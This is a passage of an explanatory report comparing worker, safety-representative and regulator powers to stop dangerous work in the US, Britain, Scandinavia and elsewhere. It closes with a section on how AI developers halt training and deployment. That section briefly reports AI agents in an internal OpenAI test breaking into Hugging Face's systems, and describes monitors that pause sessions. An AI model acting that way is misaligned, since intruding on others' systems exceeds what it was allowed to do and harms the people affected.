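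The test is what a reasonable person would have concluded at the time, so a worker doesn't have to be right. But a court applies that test later, and the U.S. Supreme Court warned that a worker who relies on the regulation risks being fired or reprimanded if a court finds that he acted unreasonably or in bad faith. Deemer and Cornwell had a very strong case, since a colleague had died twelve days earlier and their employer had banned what the foreman told them to do. A worker who stops because a sling has no certificate, as many company policies encourage, would find the test much harder to meet.

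The regulation also protects only a worker who avoids danger to himself. The U.S. Supreme Court said it gives employees no power to "clear the dangerous workplace of others", so Deemer could refuse to go onto the screen but could not stop another worker from doing so.

The regulation also doesn't guarantee pay for a worker who refuses. When Congress debated the safety law in 1970, it dropped a "strike with pay" clause that would have let workers avoid toxic substances in some cases without losing pay. The justices read the regulation to mean that an employer can't treat a worker worse than others in a similar position for refusing, but doesn't necessarily have to pay him for hours he didn't work. They left the lower court to decide on the six hours' pay. Unpaid refusal is a poor option for someone facing a lasting risk. During the pandemic, a researcher named LeRoy told the Illinois News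 Bureau that a federal paid sick leave law would spare some people with weak immune systems from having to refuse work.

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act can also protect employees who walk out together over safety, even if they have no union. Under a separate labour law, stopping work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" is not a strike, which matters to workers whose union contract forbids strikes. A union can also negotiate a right to refuse unsafe work, but it has to enforce that right through the contract because OSHA can't.

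OSHA administers more than twenty laws against reprisal, and whether they protect a worker who refuses a task depends on the law and the circumstances. A worker can't work this out while deciding whether to refuse, although a lawyer can afterwards.

### Five and a half years over six hours' pay

A worker who faces retaliation for using rights under the Occupational Safety and Health Act has 30 days to complain to OSHA. Federal courts have generally held that only the Secretary of Labor can then sue the employer under the Act, so a worker with a good case cannot pursue it in court under that law if the Labor Department declines to take it.

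The department filed suit for Deemer and Cornwell little more than a month after the reprimands. The trial judge accepted that their fear was genuine and the danger real, but ruled the regulation invalid. The Supreme Court upheld the regulation more than five and a half years after the shift, and the claim for six hours' pay was still undecided. After the fatal fall, OSHA had proposed a $600 penalty and immediate repairs to the screen. Almost five years after the accident, a review commission upheld the citation but gave Whirlpool six months to comply, and a challenge to that decision was still pending in 1980.

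Much of the delay came from testing a new legal point, so later cases could be faster. Still, the men kept their jobs and lost only part of a shift's pay, while someone who has lost his job needs money within weeks.

A weak remedy changes little in the earlier calculation. A mistaken stop cost the welder an average of $3,000 in lost earnings, which gave him a threshold of 25%. If the law restored his earnings in one case out of five, that cost would fall to $2,400 and his threshold to 21%. The law would have to restore his earnings in nine cases out of ten to lower his threshold to about 3%.

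American miners have a better procedure under the Mine Act of 1977. A miner can pursue his own case if the Labor Department declines it. If the department finds that his complaint of unfair dismissal is not frivolous, he can get his job back while the case continues. This puts the burden of delay on the employer, who can usually bear it more easily.

### Offshore workers

BSEE can cite or fine an operator that breaks the offshore rule's ban on reprisals, but the rule does not provide for reinstating a dismissed worker or paying lost wages.

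A worker on a floating rig may be able to use the Seaman's Protection Act, which covers seamen who refuse work because they reasonably fear serious injury to themselves, other seamen or the public. The worker has 180 days to complain and can go to court if the Labor Department takes too long. The Act probably would not apply to the steward who saw sparks drifting towards a gas vent, because the steward worked on a fixed platform, which is not a vessel.

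He could seek protection under the main safety law. It covers the Outer Continental Shelf but doesn't apply where another federal agency regulates the working conditions, so his employer could argue that BSEE's rules displace it. Even if he won that argument, section 1977.12 protects people who refuse their own tasks, and he had stopped somebody else's. His best protection might be to report the sparks to the authorities as well, since the law gives more protection for complaining on behalf of others than for stopping work on their behalf. In July 2010, three months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the House of Representatives passed a bill to protect offshore oil and gas workers from reprisal, but it never became law.

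### British protection for acting on behalf of others

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 would protect the steward better. Section 44 applies when a worker reasonably believes there is a serious and imminent danger. It protects workers who leave a place of danger, or refuse to return to it, if they could not reasonably be expected to avert the danger. It also protects workers who take "appropriate steps" to protect themselves or other people, which could include shouting at a crew to stop grinding next to a gas vent.

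A tribunal judges the worker's steps in light of all the circumstances, including what he knew and what advice he could get at the time. The employer has a defence if the worker acted so negligently that a reasonable employer might have treated him the same way. Section 100 makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee for these reasons, however short his service. Since May 2021, section 44 has also covered workers who are not legally employees, but section 100 still covers only employees.

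British workers can bring these claims themselves, a large advantage over the American system. But section 44 concerns harm done by the worker's own employer. If an oil company tells a contractor not to send a scaffolder back, the oil company made the decision but doesn't employ him. American law is broader on this point, at least on paper, because it says "no person" may discriminate against an employee for using his rights.

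The right to protect others also doesn't include the power to stop them from working. If the grinder crew ignores the steward, section 44 can protect his job, but it doesn't require the crew to stop.

### Representatives who can halt other people's work

Norway, Sweden, Australia and the Canadian province of Ontario give safety representatives the power to halt work. The main provisions are section 6-3 of Norway's Working Environment Act; chapter 6, section 7 of Sweden's Work Environment Act; section 85 of Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act; and sections 44 to 49 of Ontario's Occupational Health and Safety Act. Every Australian state except Victoria has adopted a version of the model law.

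| Place | Trigger | Before stopping | Training | Who ends the stop | Losses and misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Immediate danger to employees' life or health that nothing else can avert | No set procedure, but must report the stop at once | Normally at least 40 hours; not a condition of the power | Regulator decides whether work may continue | Representative not liable |
| Sweden | Immediate and serious danger to an employee's life or health | Must first seek a remedy from the employer | Employer and union share responsibility for it; not a condition of the power | Regulator, if the employer disputes the stop | Representative not liable |
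| Australia | Reasonable concern about a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard | Must consult the employer unless the danger is too urgent | Must have completed an approved course | The parties, with an inspector's help if someone asks | No personal liability for acts in good faith; disqualification for improper use |
| Ontario | Breach of safety law that endangers a worker, where delay could be serious | Supervisor investigates, then management's trained member must normally agree | Both members must be certified | Both members jointly, or an inspector | Employer can complain to the labour board about reckless or bad-faith use |

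These triggers are narrower than those in many company policies. In all four places, a representative needs more than doubts to halt work, and in Ontario there must be a breach of the law as well as a danger. Sweden sets a lower threshold for working alone, which a representative can stop if safety requires it and the employer won't act.

Under Norwegian and Swedish law, but not under the US offshore rule, a disputed job stays stopped until someone outside the company has reviewed it. This gives employers a reason to ask the regulator to decide quickly. However, a mistaken stop can last longer than it would if a manager on site could overrule it.

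Ontario's usual procedure for stopping dangerous work gives management something close to a veto. Workplace safety committees include certified members representing workers and management, and normally both must agree before they can direct the employer to stop work. If they disagree, either can call an inspector, but work continues in the meantime. A worker member can act alone only if the labour board has allowed it or the employer has agreed. The restart rule is better because it gives the person who objected a say in whether the danger is gone. Once the employer has dealt with the danger, the two members who gave the direction can cancel it together.

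In Australia, a representative can direct only workers in their own group to stop work. If the steward's representative acted for the caterers alone, he could tell them to leave the galley but couldn't tell the drilling contractor's workers to stop grinding. A joint group of workers from several businesses would solve this, if the businesses agreed to it before the danger arose.

### Following a stop in Sweden

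Suppose the cracked trench in California had been in Sweden. The crew's safety representative sees the crack and asks the foreman to support the wall. The foreman tells him to use caution and carry on, as the California crew's boss did. Because the representative asked for a remedy and didn't get one, he can order everyone out of the trench.

Pappers' *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024), a form from the Swedish paper workers' union, shows what the safety representative might write down. He would describe the task, the danger and what he fears will happen if work continues. He would also record any proposed remedy, whether he spoke to management before the stop, and what managers replied and why. In this case, he would write that the wall might bury the crew, that it needs supports, and that the foreman thought caution was enough.

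The foreman can settle the matter by installing the supports. If his company thinks the trench is safe, it can ask Arbetsmiljöverket, the Swedish Work Environment Authority, to decide. According to the authority's annual report for 2025, officials can often get the two sides to agree on a solution, and then they don't inspect or rule. They sometimes decide from documents and phone calls, and sometimes visit the site. If they find no immediate and serious danger, the crew goes back into the trench, and the representative owes the company nothing for the lost time.

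A Swedish safety representative also takes on none of the employer's legal responsibility. LO, the Swedish trade union confederation, makes this point in *Skyddsombudets rättigheter*, which describes the representative as solely a spokesman for the workers. If a wall falls on a day when the representative could have stopped the job but stayed silent, the duty is still the employer's. Sweden has thus dealt with part of the United Steelworkers' concern about calling stop-work authority an "obligation".

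### Britain's choice offshore

British offshore safety representatives have no power to order anybody to stop work. Under the 1989 regulations, the whole offshore workforce, including contractors' employees, elects them. They can inspect the installation, investigate hazards, raise them with the installation manager and contact the regulator. A 1992 Act protected them against victimisation, and later employment law extended similar protection to the rest of the country.

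The argument for the British arrangement is that an installation needs one person in command. As at a refinery, this argument is stronger against letting representatives shut down a process than against letting them clear people off a scaffold, and Norway runs a large offshore industry where representatives have the power to halt work. The British arrangement also means that a representative can only keep asking the manager to stop, as Davidson did on Claymore. Protection against dismissal makes it safer to ask again, but it doesn't give the manager a reason to agree.

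### A power that few people use

Arbetsmiljöverket counts the stops that employers refer to it. These figures leave out any stop that a company accepted without calling the authority.

| Year | Stops referred | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103 | 62 |
| 2022 | 103 | 47 |
| 2023 | 90 | 39 |
| 2024 | 76 | 31 |
| 2025 | 112 | 51 |

Sweden has about 96,000 union-appointed safety representatives, according to Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a report to the government on how to attract more of them. There was roughly one referred stop in 2025 for every 860 representatives. The 96,000 figure is approximate because Sweden closed its central register in 2008, and the total combines unions' own counts with a newspaper's survey.

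Health and social care accounted for 36 of the 112 stops in 2025, education for 19 and transport for 12. The most common reasons were threats and violence, and the indoor environment. Construction was one of several industries grouped as "others", which had 37 stops in total. The figures are therefore better evidence of how the law works in hospitals and schools than on building sites.

The authority's figures on stops cover the number of cases and inspections but not how many rulings went each way. Even a published rate of upheld stops would be hard to interpret, because a case never gets a ruling if the employer quickly accepts that the danger is real. Doubtful stops are therefore probably overrepresented among the rulings. A representative could be right most of the time and still lose half the cases that inspectors decide.

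Representatives who aren't satisfied with an employer's answer to a safety concern can also ask the authority to take a position while work continues. They did so 469 times in 2025, about four times as often as employers referred stops to the authority. This option suits problems that develop slowly, such as a corroding pipe.

The low number of stops could also mean that representatives hold back. For the 2024 report, a polling company ran focus groups with 54 people from unions and employers' organisations. Union participants described fear of falling out with managers and colleagues. They thought some workers avoid the role because others see it as troublesome and they might lose their next contract by taking it. Participants from employers' organisations also mentioned possible conflict and a negative image of the role. The organisations chose who took part, so the groups can't show how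 common these fears are.

Insecure workers are therefore less likely to have one of their own as a representative, although they may most need someone else to stop the work. Sweden partly addresses this with regional representatives, whom unions appoint to cover many small workplaces. Unions reported about 1,550 of them in 2022. A regional representative employed by the union can't lose his job because a builder dislikes a stop, but he is unlikely to be on site when a hazard appears.

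### Do representatives misuse it?

Employers have long objected that workers would abuse a power to stop work. Whirlpool argued that Congress had refused to give employees a unilateral right to walk off the job because workers might use it to intimidate or harass their employers. Business groups had raised a similar objection to letting federal inspectors shut down plants. The congressman who withdrew that proposal acknowledged their fear of abuse but said there was no documentation for it.

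The Swedish figures suggest that misuse is not widespread. An employer facing an unjustified stop has a strong reason to call the authority, since work may otherwise remain halted. If representatives routinely stopped work to win arguments about pay or staffing, employers would probably refer far more than about a hundred cases a year nationwide. Referrals rose by 47% between 2024 and 2025, but worse conditions or bolder representatives could explain the rise as easily as abuse. In 2021, 30 of the 103 cases concerned the coronavirus, a real hazard.

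The figures don't include threats that succeed without a stop. A manager may concede something unrelated to safety because a representative has hinted at a stop, and no regulator would hear of it. The figures also don't show how much mistaken stops cost. One mistaken stop on an offshore installation could cost more than dozens in schools, and in Norway and Sweden the employer can't recover the money from the representative.

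That immunity is still worth keeping, because few people would stop a large job if they might have to pay for an honest mistake. Australia and Ontario can deal with bad faith more directly, by taking the power away from the person who abused it. Ontario's requirement that management's member also agree is a much cruder safeguard, since it blocks justified stops too.

### Evidence from American coal mines

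The best evidence on whether organised workers make a dangerous workplace safer comes from coal mining. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared union and non-union underground mines in the United States between 1993 and 2010. The main union, the United Mine Workers of America, had safety committees at its mines, and an agreement with mine operators let the committees shut down hazardous sections in extreme cases.

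Morantz used records from 2,635 mines and adjusted for differences such as size, age, productivity, district and past safety penalties. Union mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures, amputations and burns, and 29% to 83% fewer deaths (95% confidence intervals). The range for deaths is wide because there were only 353 in the whole period, 75 of them at union mines.

Union mines also reported about 35% more non-traumatic injuries, which include strains that build up over time. Morantz took this as a sign that union and non-union mines report injuries differently, since a sore back is easier to leave out of the records than a missing finger or a death. A company that judged its safety by total injuries would have concluded that the union made its mines less safe.

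The comparison can't prove that unions caused the difference. Union miners were somewhat older, and they may have had more experience or better pay, but Morantz lacked data on these for each mine. Among the 164 mines that gained or lost a union, the reduction in traumatic injuries during union periods shrank to about 10% and was no longer statistically significant, though deaths were still much lower. Morantz gave this test little weight because many of those mines had changed hands, closed for a time or cut production sharply around the same date. That is reasonable, but it means the result depends on comparisons between different mines. Other researchers can't easily repeat those comparisons because the US energy department's statistics agency did not allow Morantz to share its data on which mines were unionised.

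The study provides even less evidence about the effect of the power to stop work. The committees that held this power also inspected mines, trained miners, accompanied federal inspectors and spoke up for individual workers, and all of this came with the union. Morantz had no count of how often a committee closed a section, so any of those activities could account for the lower injury rate. The power might also have prevented injuries without anyone using it, if managers fixed a bad roof because they knew the committee could close the section.

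The timing suggests that the power was not enough by itself. The union's committees already had it in the 1980s, but between 1993 and 1998 union mines had only 8% fewer traumatic injuries than non-union mines, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap then widened to more than 30%. Deaths don't follow the same pattern, so this is weak evidence at best. Morantz thought the most likely explanation was that the union had begun training its safety committees more systematically in the 1980s, and that it took years (a generation, according to one union official) to build up a group of miners who knew how to use their rights.

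## Stop orders issued by regulators

A federal mine inspector can order miners out of part of an American coal mine without the agreement of the owner or the union's safety committee. A worker who halts a job usually needs the employer to respect the stop, or a court to provide a remedy afterwards. An inspector doesn't depend on the employer or its client for his next job, and a manager who defies his order breaks the law. Swedish inspectors also settle disputes over stops called by safety representatives, but most stop orders begin when an inspector finds a danger himself.

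### The British prohibition notice

In Britain, a single inspector can stop a job immediately. Section 18 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* makes the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) the main enforcer. The Office for Nuclear Regulation covers nuclear sites, and local councils cover the workplaces that regulations assign to them.

Section 22 lets an inspector serve a prohibition notice if he "is of the opinion" that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury. The notice must state what creates the risk. The inspector doesn't have to believe that anyone has broken the law, but if he does believe so, he must identify the provision and give his reasons. He serves the notice on whoever controls the activity, which could be an operator or a contractor. He can also prohibit an activity that hasn't started, so an inspector who knew about a faulty level gauge could prohibit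 a refinery startup planned for the next day.

The danger doesn't have to be imminent either. According to HSE's *Businesses ordered to stop work with engineered stone after failing safety inspections*, by the end of May 2026 inspectors had ordered four companies to stop working with the stone because they lacked controls on its dust, which causes silicosis, an incurable lung disease that usually takes years to develop. In July, HSE announced its first prohibition notice against an occupational health provider, whose untrained and unsupervised staff might have missed early signs of asthma and hearing loss. Its checks gave employers false assurance, although the provider itself wasn't exposing anyone to dust or noise. A British inspector can therefore act more freely on slow dangers than the offshore technician who finds a thinning gas pipe under the US rule.

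A prohibition notice can take effect immediately or after a set period. A delay could make sense at a refinery, where an abrupt shutdown adds risks. The employer has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, but the notice stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it. HSE's milder order, the improvement notice, gives an employer time to correct a breach of the law, and an appeal suspends it automatically.

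Suspending an order during an appeal can be dangerous if the regulator is right. In 2025 a court fined Cambridgeshire County Council £6 million over its guided busway, where three people had died in ten years. According to Mondaq's *2025's Five Most Important UK Health & Safety Prosecutions*, HSE was particularly critical of the council for appealing against enforcement action instead of dealing with the risks. More people were killed or badly hurt in the meantime.

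Breaking a prohibition notice is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine. This applies even if a tribunal later cancels it, so an employer who is sure the inspector is wrong still has to stop work before challenging the notice.

### American stop orders

Federal workplace inspectors in the United States have much less power, because Congress dropped the proposal to let them shut down plants. An OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger must tell the employer and the workers, and can recommend that the Labor Department ask a federal court for an order. The court can act before hearing from the employer, but an order made that way lasts no more than five days. If a trench might collapse within the hour, the inspector's warning will probably help the workers more than the court can. Some states that run their own safety programmes have stronger powers. Washington,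 where a passing state inspector stopped the sewer job in the collapsing trench, allows immediate orders.

Under section 107(a) of the Mine Act, a mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must work out how far it extends and order everyone out of that area, except for people such as those needed to fix the danger. The inspector doesn't need a court's approval, and neither the review commission nor the courts can suspend the order while the operator challenges it.

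| Regulator | What justifies a stop | Who orders it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE (Britain) | Risk of serious personal injury | An inspector | Employer remedies the danger, or a tribunal cancels the notice |
| OSHA (most US workplaces) | Danger of death or serious harm that is too urgent for ordinary enforcement | A federal court | The order expires or the court lifts it |
| Mine Safety and Health Administration (US mines) | Danger of death or serious harm before anyone can correct it | An inspector | An inspector finds that the danger and its causes have gone |
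| BSEE (US offshore) | A sufficiently serious breach of its rules | An inspector | Operator corrects the breach |
| New York City Department of Buildings | Unsafe building work or a breach of the construction codes | The department | The department lifts the order |

BSEE can shut in a single piece of equipment or a whole facility, which makes it easier to act on a fault that doesn't justify closing a platform. New York's building department can likewise stop all or part of the work on a site. Its civil penalty for breaking an order is $6,000 the first time and $12,000 after that, which a property developer with a crane on hire might be tempted to treat as a cost of staying on schedule. British directors have a stronger reason to obey because they might go to prison for breaking an order.

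### Who decides that the danger has gone

A prohibition notice forbids the activity unless the employer has fixed the problems listed in the notice. The Act doesn't require the inspector to come back and approve the restart. The employer decides whether the fix is good enough, and risks prosecution if it isn't.

This gets people back to work quickly and suits a simple repair such as a missing guardrail. It is less reassuring when the employer doesn't understand the danger. The group on the *Deepwater Horizon* believed that the bladder effect explained their pressure reading, so a threat of prosecution might not have changed their decision. An American mine operator has to convince an inspector, who can ask for evidence and has no interest in the next shift's output. The inspector must also find that whatever caused the danger is gone, so clearing away a roof fall isn't enough if the rest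 of the roof is still loose. But a safe mine may stand idle until an inspector is free to look at it.

Under British law, an inspector can withdraw a notice that has not yet taken effect, but the Act has no provision for withdrawing an immediate one. An employer can fix a real danger, but if the danger never existed, there may be nothing to fix, and the inspector cannot cancel the notice even if he accepts that he was wrong. This happened to Chevron in the North Sea.

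### The steps to Chevron's helideck

In April 2013, HSE inspector Conner and three specialist colleagues visited an offshore installation operated by Chevron, which people reached mainly by helicopter. The inspectors concluded that corrosion had made the metal stairs and walkways to the helideck unsafe. One of them hit a panel with a firefighting axe to see how badly the metal had corroded. Conner served a prohibition notice stating that the weakened metal "compromises safe evacuation" and that people risked serious injury.

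Chevron appealed in May. In July it had the metalwork taken off the installation and tested, and an expert reported the results in March 2014. Every piece passed the British Standard strength test except the panel the inspector had hit. The axe had damaged that panel too badly to tell whether it would otherwise have passed.

HSE's lawyers argued that the tribunal should ignore the tests, because Conner couldn't have known the results when he served the notice. The tribunal said it would have upheld the notice, with some changes, on the information available in April 2013. But it took the test results into account, found that there had been no risk of serious injury, and cancelled the notice.

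The courts disagreed about whether a tribunal hearing an appeal against a notice could consider later evidence. In 2015 the Court of Appeal ruled in a case about another company, Rotary Yorkshire, that a tribunal should consider only what the inspector knew or ought to have known. Lord Justice Laws reasoned that an inspector may be right to act on a danger even if later events show there was none. He worried that an appeal based on later evidence would cast doubt on a notice that the inspector may have had a duty to serve. The Scottish court that heard Conner's appeal disagreed because this rule would leave an employer no way to show that the inspector had his facts wrong.

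The UK Supreme Court settled the matter in Chevron's favour in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018). Lady Black, with whom the other four judges agreed, said that the inspector's opinion brings a notice into existence, but that the appeal is against the notice itself. The tribunal has to decide whether the risk existed when the inspector served the notice, and can use any relevant evidence, including evidence that came to light afterwards. She also thought it would be unfair to exclude later evidence, because an employer might then have to do repairs that tests had shown to be unnecessary, or remain exposed to prosecution over a danger that never existed.

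Gray and Gillespie (2018) wrote that the decision had "effectively overruled" the Rotary Yorkshire judgment. That is a fair description, although Peter Gray had represented Chevron. Gunnyeon (2018), in *HSE appeals*, noted that notices had until recently been hard to overturn even when a company could show there had been no risk.

### Judging the notice without blaming the inspector

Laws had a good point about risk. Suppose an inspector sees twenty corroded walkways that look alike, and one in twenty walkways in that condition would give way under a person. He can't tell which one, so he closes them all. Tests later show that nineteen were sound. Closing all twenty was the right decision, but under the UK Supreme Court's approach, the owners of those nineteen can have their notices cancelled. A regulator that counted cancelled notices as errors would conclude that this inspector was wrong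 95% of the time, and would soon discourage its inspectors from closing walkways that might be dangerous.

Lady Black responded to this by saying that new evidence about the risk is no criticism of the inspector, who often has to act urgently and without full information. She added that inspectors might even feel freer to serve a notice if they know that an appeal can correct it. That is plausible, but she offered no evidence of how inspectors behave. An inspector who has to defend a notice against a large company's experts may be more reluctant to serve another, even if no judge criticises him.

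Her approach is still the better one, because the facts matter to the employer as well as whether the inspector behaved reasonably. A public notice can damage the employer's reputation and its chances of winning contracts. HSE told the court that employers very commonly appeal to keep a notice off its public register. If later tests show that the steel was sound, leaving the notice on the register would mislead customers about the employer's safety.

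The ruling favours employers who can pay for tests. Chevron could afford to remove a set of stairs from an offshore installation and commission an expert, while a small builder with the same complaint might find it cheaper to make an unnecessary repair. Later evidence can also help the inspector, for instance if a test shows that a panel was weaker than it looked.

Section 24 lets the tribunal cancel, uphold or change a notice, but it doesn't provide for paying the employer's losses from the stop. The dispute over Chevron's notice took almost five years, mostly because of the legal question. HSE had warned that letting in later evidence would add delay and cost. Lady Black replied that employers under a notice have every reason to act quickly, but Chevron's own expert report arrived 11 months after the inspection.

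American mining law deals with these problems differently. The commission that reviews withdrawal orders asks roughly what Laws asked, which is whether the inspector investigated reasonably and whether the facts he knew or could have found supported the order. An operator can therefore lose even if the mine turns out to have been safe. Whatever the review decides, the Mine Act also requires the operator to pay miners for the rest of the interrupted shift and for up to four hours of the next one. This gives miners less reason to hide a danger from an inspector, although they could still lose wages in a long closure.

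### How many orders

| Year (April to March) | HSE inspections | All notices | Prohibition notices | Prosecutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | – | About 7,000 | About 1,800 | 248 |
| 2024/25 | Over 13,200 | Over 4,400 | About 1,200 | 246 |
| 2025/26 | 14,927 (provisional) | Over 4,800 | – | 265 |

The 2024/25 figures come from HSE's *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025), and the previous year's come from the law firm DAC Beachcroft. For 2025/26, the provisional number of inspections comes from HSE (2026), and the notices and prosecutions come from Bridges's *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks*. Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026) gives 250 prosecutions for roughly the same period, so the prosecution figure may depend on the dates or on what HSE counted.

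Changes in where HSE sent its inspectors could help explain why the number of prohibition notices fell by a third in one year. In 2025/26, for example, 11,764 of the inspections were about health topics such as noise, dust and asbestos, and inspectors on those visits will come across fewer dangers like collapsing trenches. Other explanations seem weaker. British workplaces are unlikely to have become a third less dangerous in a year, and fear of appeals isn't an obvious cause because the fall came six years after the Chevron ruling.

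Relative to population, WorkSafe New Zealand issues far more prohibition notices than HSE and visits far more workplaces. *WorkSafe strengthens frontline capability and practical support to make work safer* (2026) reports 1,081 prohibition notices and 12,880 workplace assessments in 2025/26. That is nearly as many notices as HSE issued in 2024/25, in a country with less than a tenth of Britain's population. Both regulators issued eight or nine notices for every hundred visits, so New Zealand's inspectors don't seem much quicker to stop work once they arrive.

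HSE's headline figures leave out appeals and don't separate prosecutions for breaking a notice from other prosecutions. HSE waits about five weeks before adding a notice to its public register, partly to allow for appeals, and never adds one that an employer has successfully challenged. This is fair to the employer, but it means outsiders can't use the register to find out how often inspectors are mistaken.

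### Do inspections and orders prevent injuries?

The best evidence on inspections comes from California, where the state regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and injury costs fell 26% more. Random selection matters because regulators often visit after an accident, and a workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will probably improve anyway.

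These results measure the effect of a whole inspection, which can include advice, citations, fines and embarrassment for the manager. California's inspectors can also prohibit the use of a dangerous place or machine, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of those orders from that of the rest of the inspection.

Haviland and colleagues (2012) found that injuries at Pennsylvania factories fell by about a fifth in the two years after federal inspections that led to a penalty. They found no such effect after inspections without one. The workplaces were not chosen at random, so those penalized may have differed in other ways. Federal inspectors can't order work to stop, so stop orders are unlikely to explain the improvement. Penalties seem to make employers take inspections seriously, and prohibition notices might do the same, but the study didn't test this.

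A stop order also has a more direct effect that injury rates measure poorly. If an inspector orders workers out of a trench ten minutes before it collapses, the order saves everyone who was in it, but one trench barely changes an industry's figures. Because Texas City's injury rate was low, an order that kept the tower shut down would have looked like lost production for no benefit.

Comparing sites that received a stop order with sites that didn't would be misleading, because inspectors stop the most dangerous jobs. Since some inspectors are stricter than others, a regulator could allow a fairer test by assigning similar sites to inspectors at random. Researchers could then check whether the stricter inspectors' sites had fewer serious accidents afterwards. They would need many sites, because serious accidents are rare.

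Regulators' own surveys can't replace evidence about injuries. HSE says that 77% of employers acted as a result of a visit, and WorkSafe New Zealand says that 95% of surveyed workplaces that identified improvements had made them or were doing so. An employer can truthfully report that it bought new guardrails, but that doesn't show whether they prevented any falls.

### Too few inspectors, too rarely there

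Timms (2025) told Parliament in *Health and Safety Executive* that HSE had the equivalent of 899 full-time inspector staff in October 2025, including trainees and managers. Of these, 666 were in the two grades that do most of its operational work. If they carried out all 14,927 inspections in 2025/26, each made about 22 on average. They also had nearly 5,500 accident investigations due that year. Britain has well over a million employers, so at this rate HSE would need more than 65 years to visit each one once.

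Targeting inspections helps. HSE concentrates on dangerous industries and has a separate programme for offshore installations and major chemical sites. American law goes further by requiring at least four complete inspections of every underground mine each year. Even then, an inspector is away from any given part of the mine most of the time, so the people beside the machine when something goes wrong will nearly always be workers.

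Prospect, the union that represents HSE's inspectors, calculated that the agency's funding fell by 43% in real terms between 2009/10 and 2021/22. The union has an interest in a larger budget. HSE's spending rose from £245 million in 2020/21 to £310 million in 2024/25, but inflation accounts for some of the increase, and HSE also took on new work regulating chemicals and tall buildings. In the United States, Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026) reported that OSHA had 736 inspectors in June 2025, down from 846 in February 2024.

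Targets for the number of visits can make things worse. HSE aimed for 14,000 proactive inspections in 2025/26 and was behind after nine months. It then did 5,311 in the last three months, up from 3,018 in the previous three. The extra visits may have been good, but an inspector catching up with a target has a reason to avoid a site where a disputed notice could take up the rest of the week.

Even with more inspectors, regulators would still depend on what companies could show them. Conner's colleague could do a crude test of a walkway by hitting it with an axe, but inspectors can't test the cement at the bottom of a well that way. At Richmond, an outside inspector would probably have received the same mistaken assurance about the leaking pipe as everyone else. Inspectors can also miss obvious faults, as they did on Piper Alpha.

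The British notice partly compensates for this, because an inspector can act on a reasonable opinion without proving the danger first. Lady Black thought this encouraged employers to keep good evidence that their work was safe, which they could show an inspector to avoid a notice. That incentive works if the inspector knows what to ask for, but inspectors are much less likely to ask about a test the company skipped or a warning it never wrote down.

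Workers can tell inspectors about dangers at their workplace. In 2024/25, Britain's Health and Safety Executive made more than 2,700 inspections after receiving intelligence about a workplace. Where people are afraid to report a danger, an inspector with the power to stop the job may never come.

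## Who can halt training or deployment at AI developers today

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their own work in 2026. According to public accounts, the companies made these decisions themselves, without an order from a regulator, and needed nobody's permission to resume.

### Training, internal use and release

A training run is a long computing job that adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, to improve its performance. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Developers save copies of the weights during a run, so they can normally resume a halted run from the last copy. A run is therefore much safer to stop than a refinery unit, though the developer still pays for idle chips and may fall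 behind a competitor.

Internal use means running the model inside the company to test it, write code or do research. To halt it, the company cuts off access or ends the jobs that run the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such halt. Staff had limited access to a model built for long tasks, and it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The new monitor can pause a session, but the user, who wants the task finished, decides whether the pause was a false alarm and whether to continue.

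Before releasing a model to people outside the company, a developer can halt the release by not going ahead. Afterwards, it can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

A power to block releases doesn't cover training or internal use. During an internal OpenAI test in July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

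### Who decides on paper

An AI developer's safety framework sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of 12 developers. Nine included conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight included conditions for halting development. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind included both. Setting conditions in advance is valuable, as the *Deepwater Horizon* crew's improvised pressure test showed, but someone still has to decide whether a model has met them.

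OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capabilities. A model with "Critical" capabilities also needs them during development. A staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

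The people in these roles change often. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that the head of preparedness had moved to other work less than a year after taking over. OpenAI said it had put all safety governance under the Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. By December the company was advertising for a new head of preparedness, whose duties would include running capability tests and setting risk thresholds, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Rotation brings in fresh views, but a leader with a few months left may find it harder to resist a chief executive who wants to go ahead.

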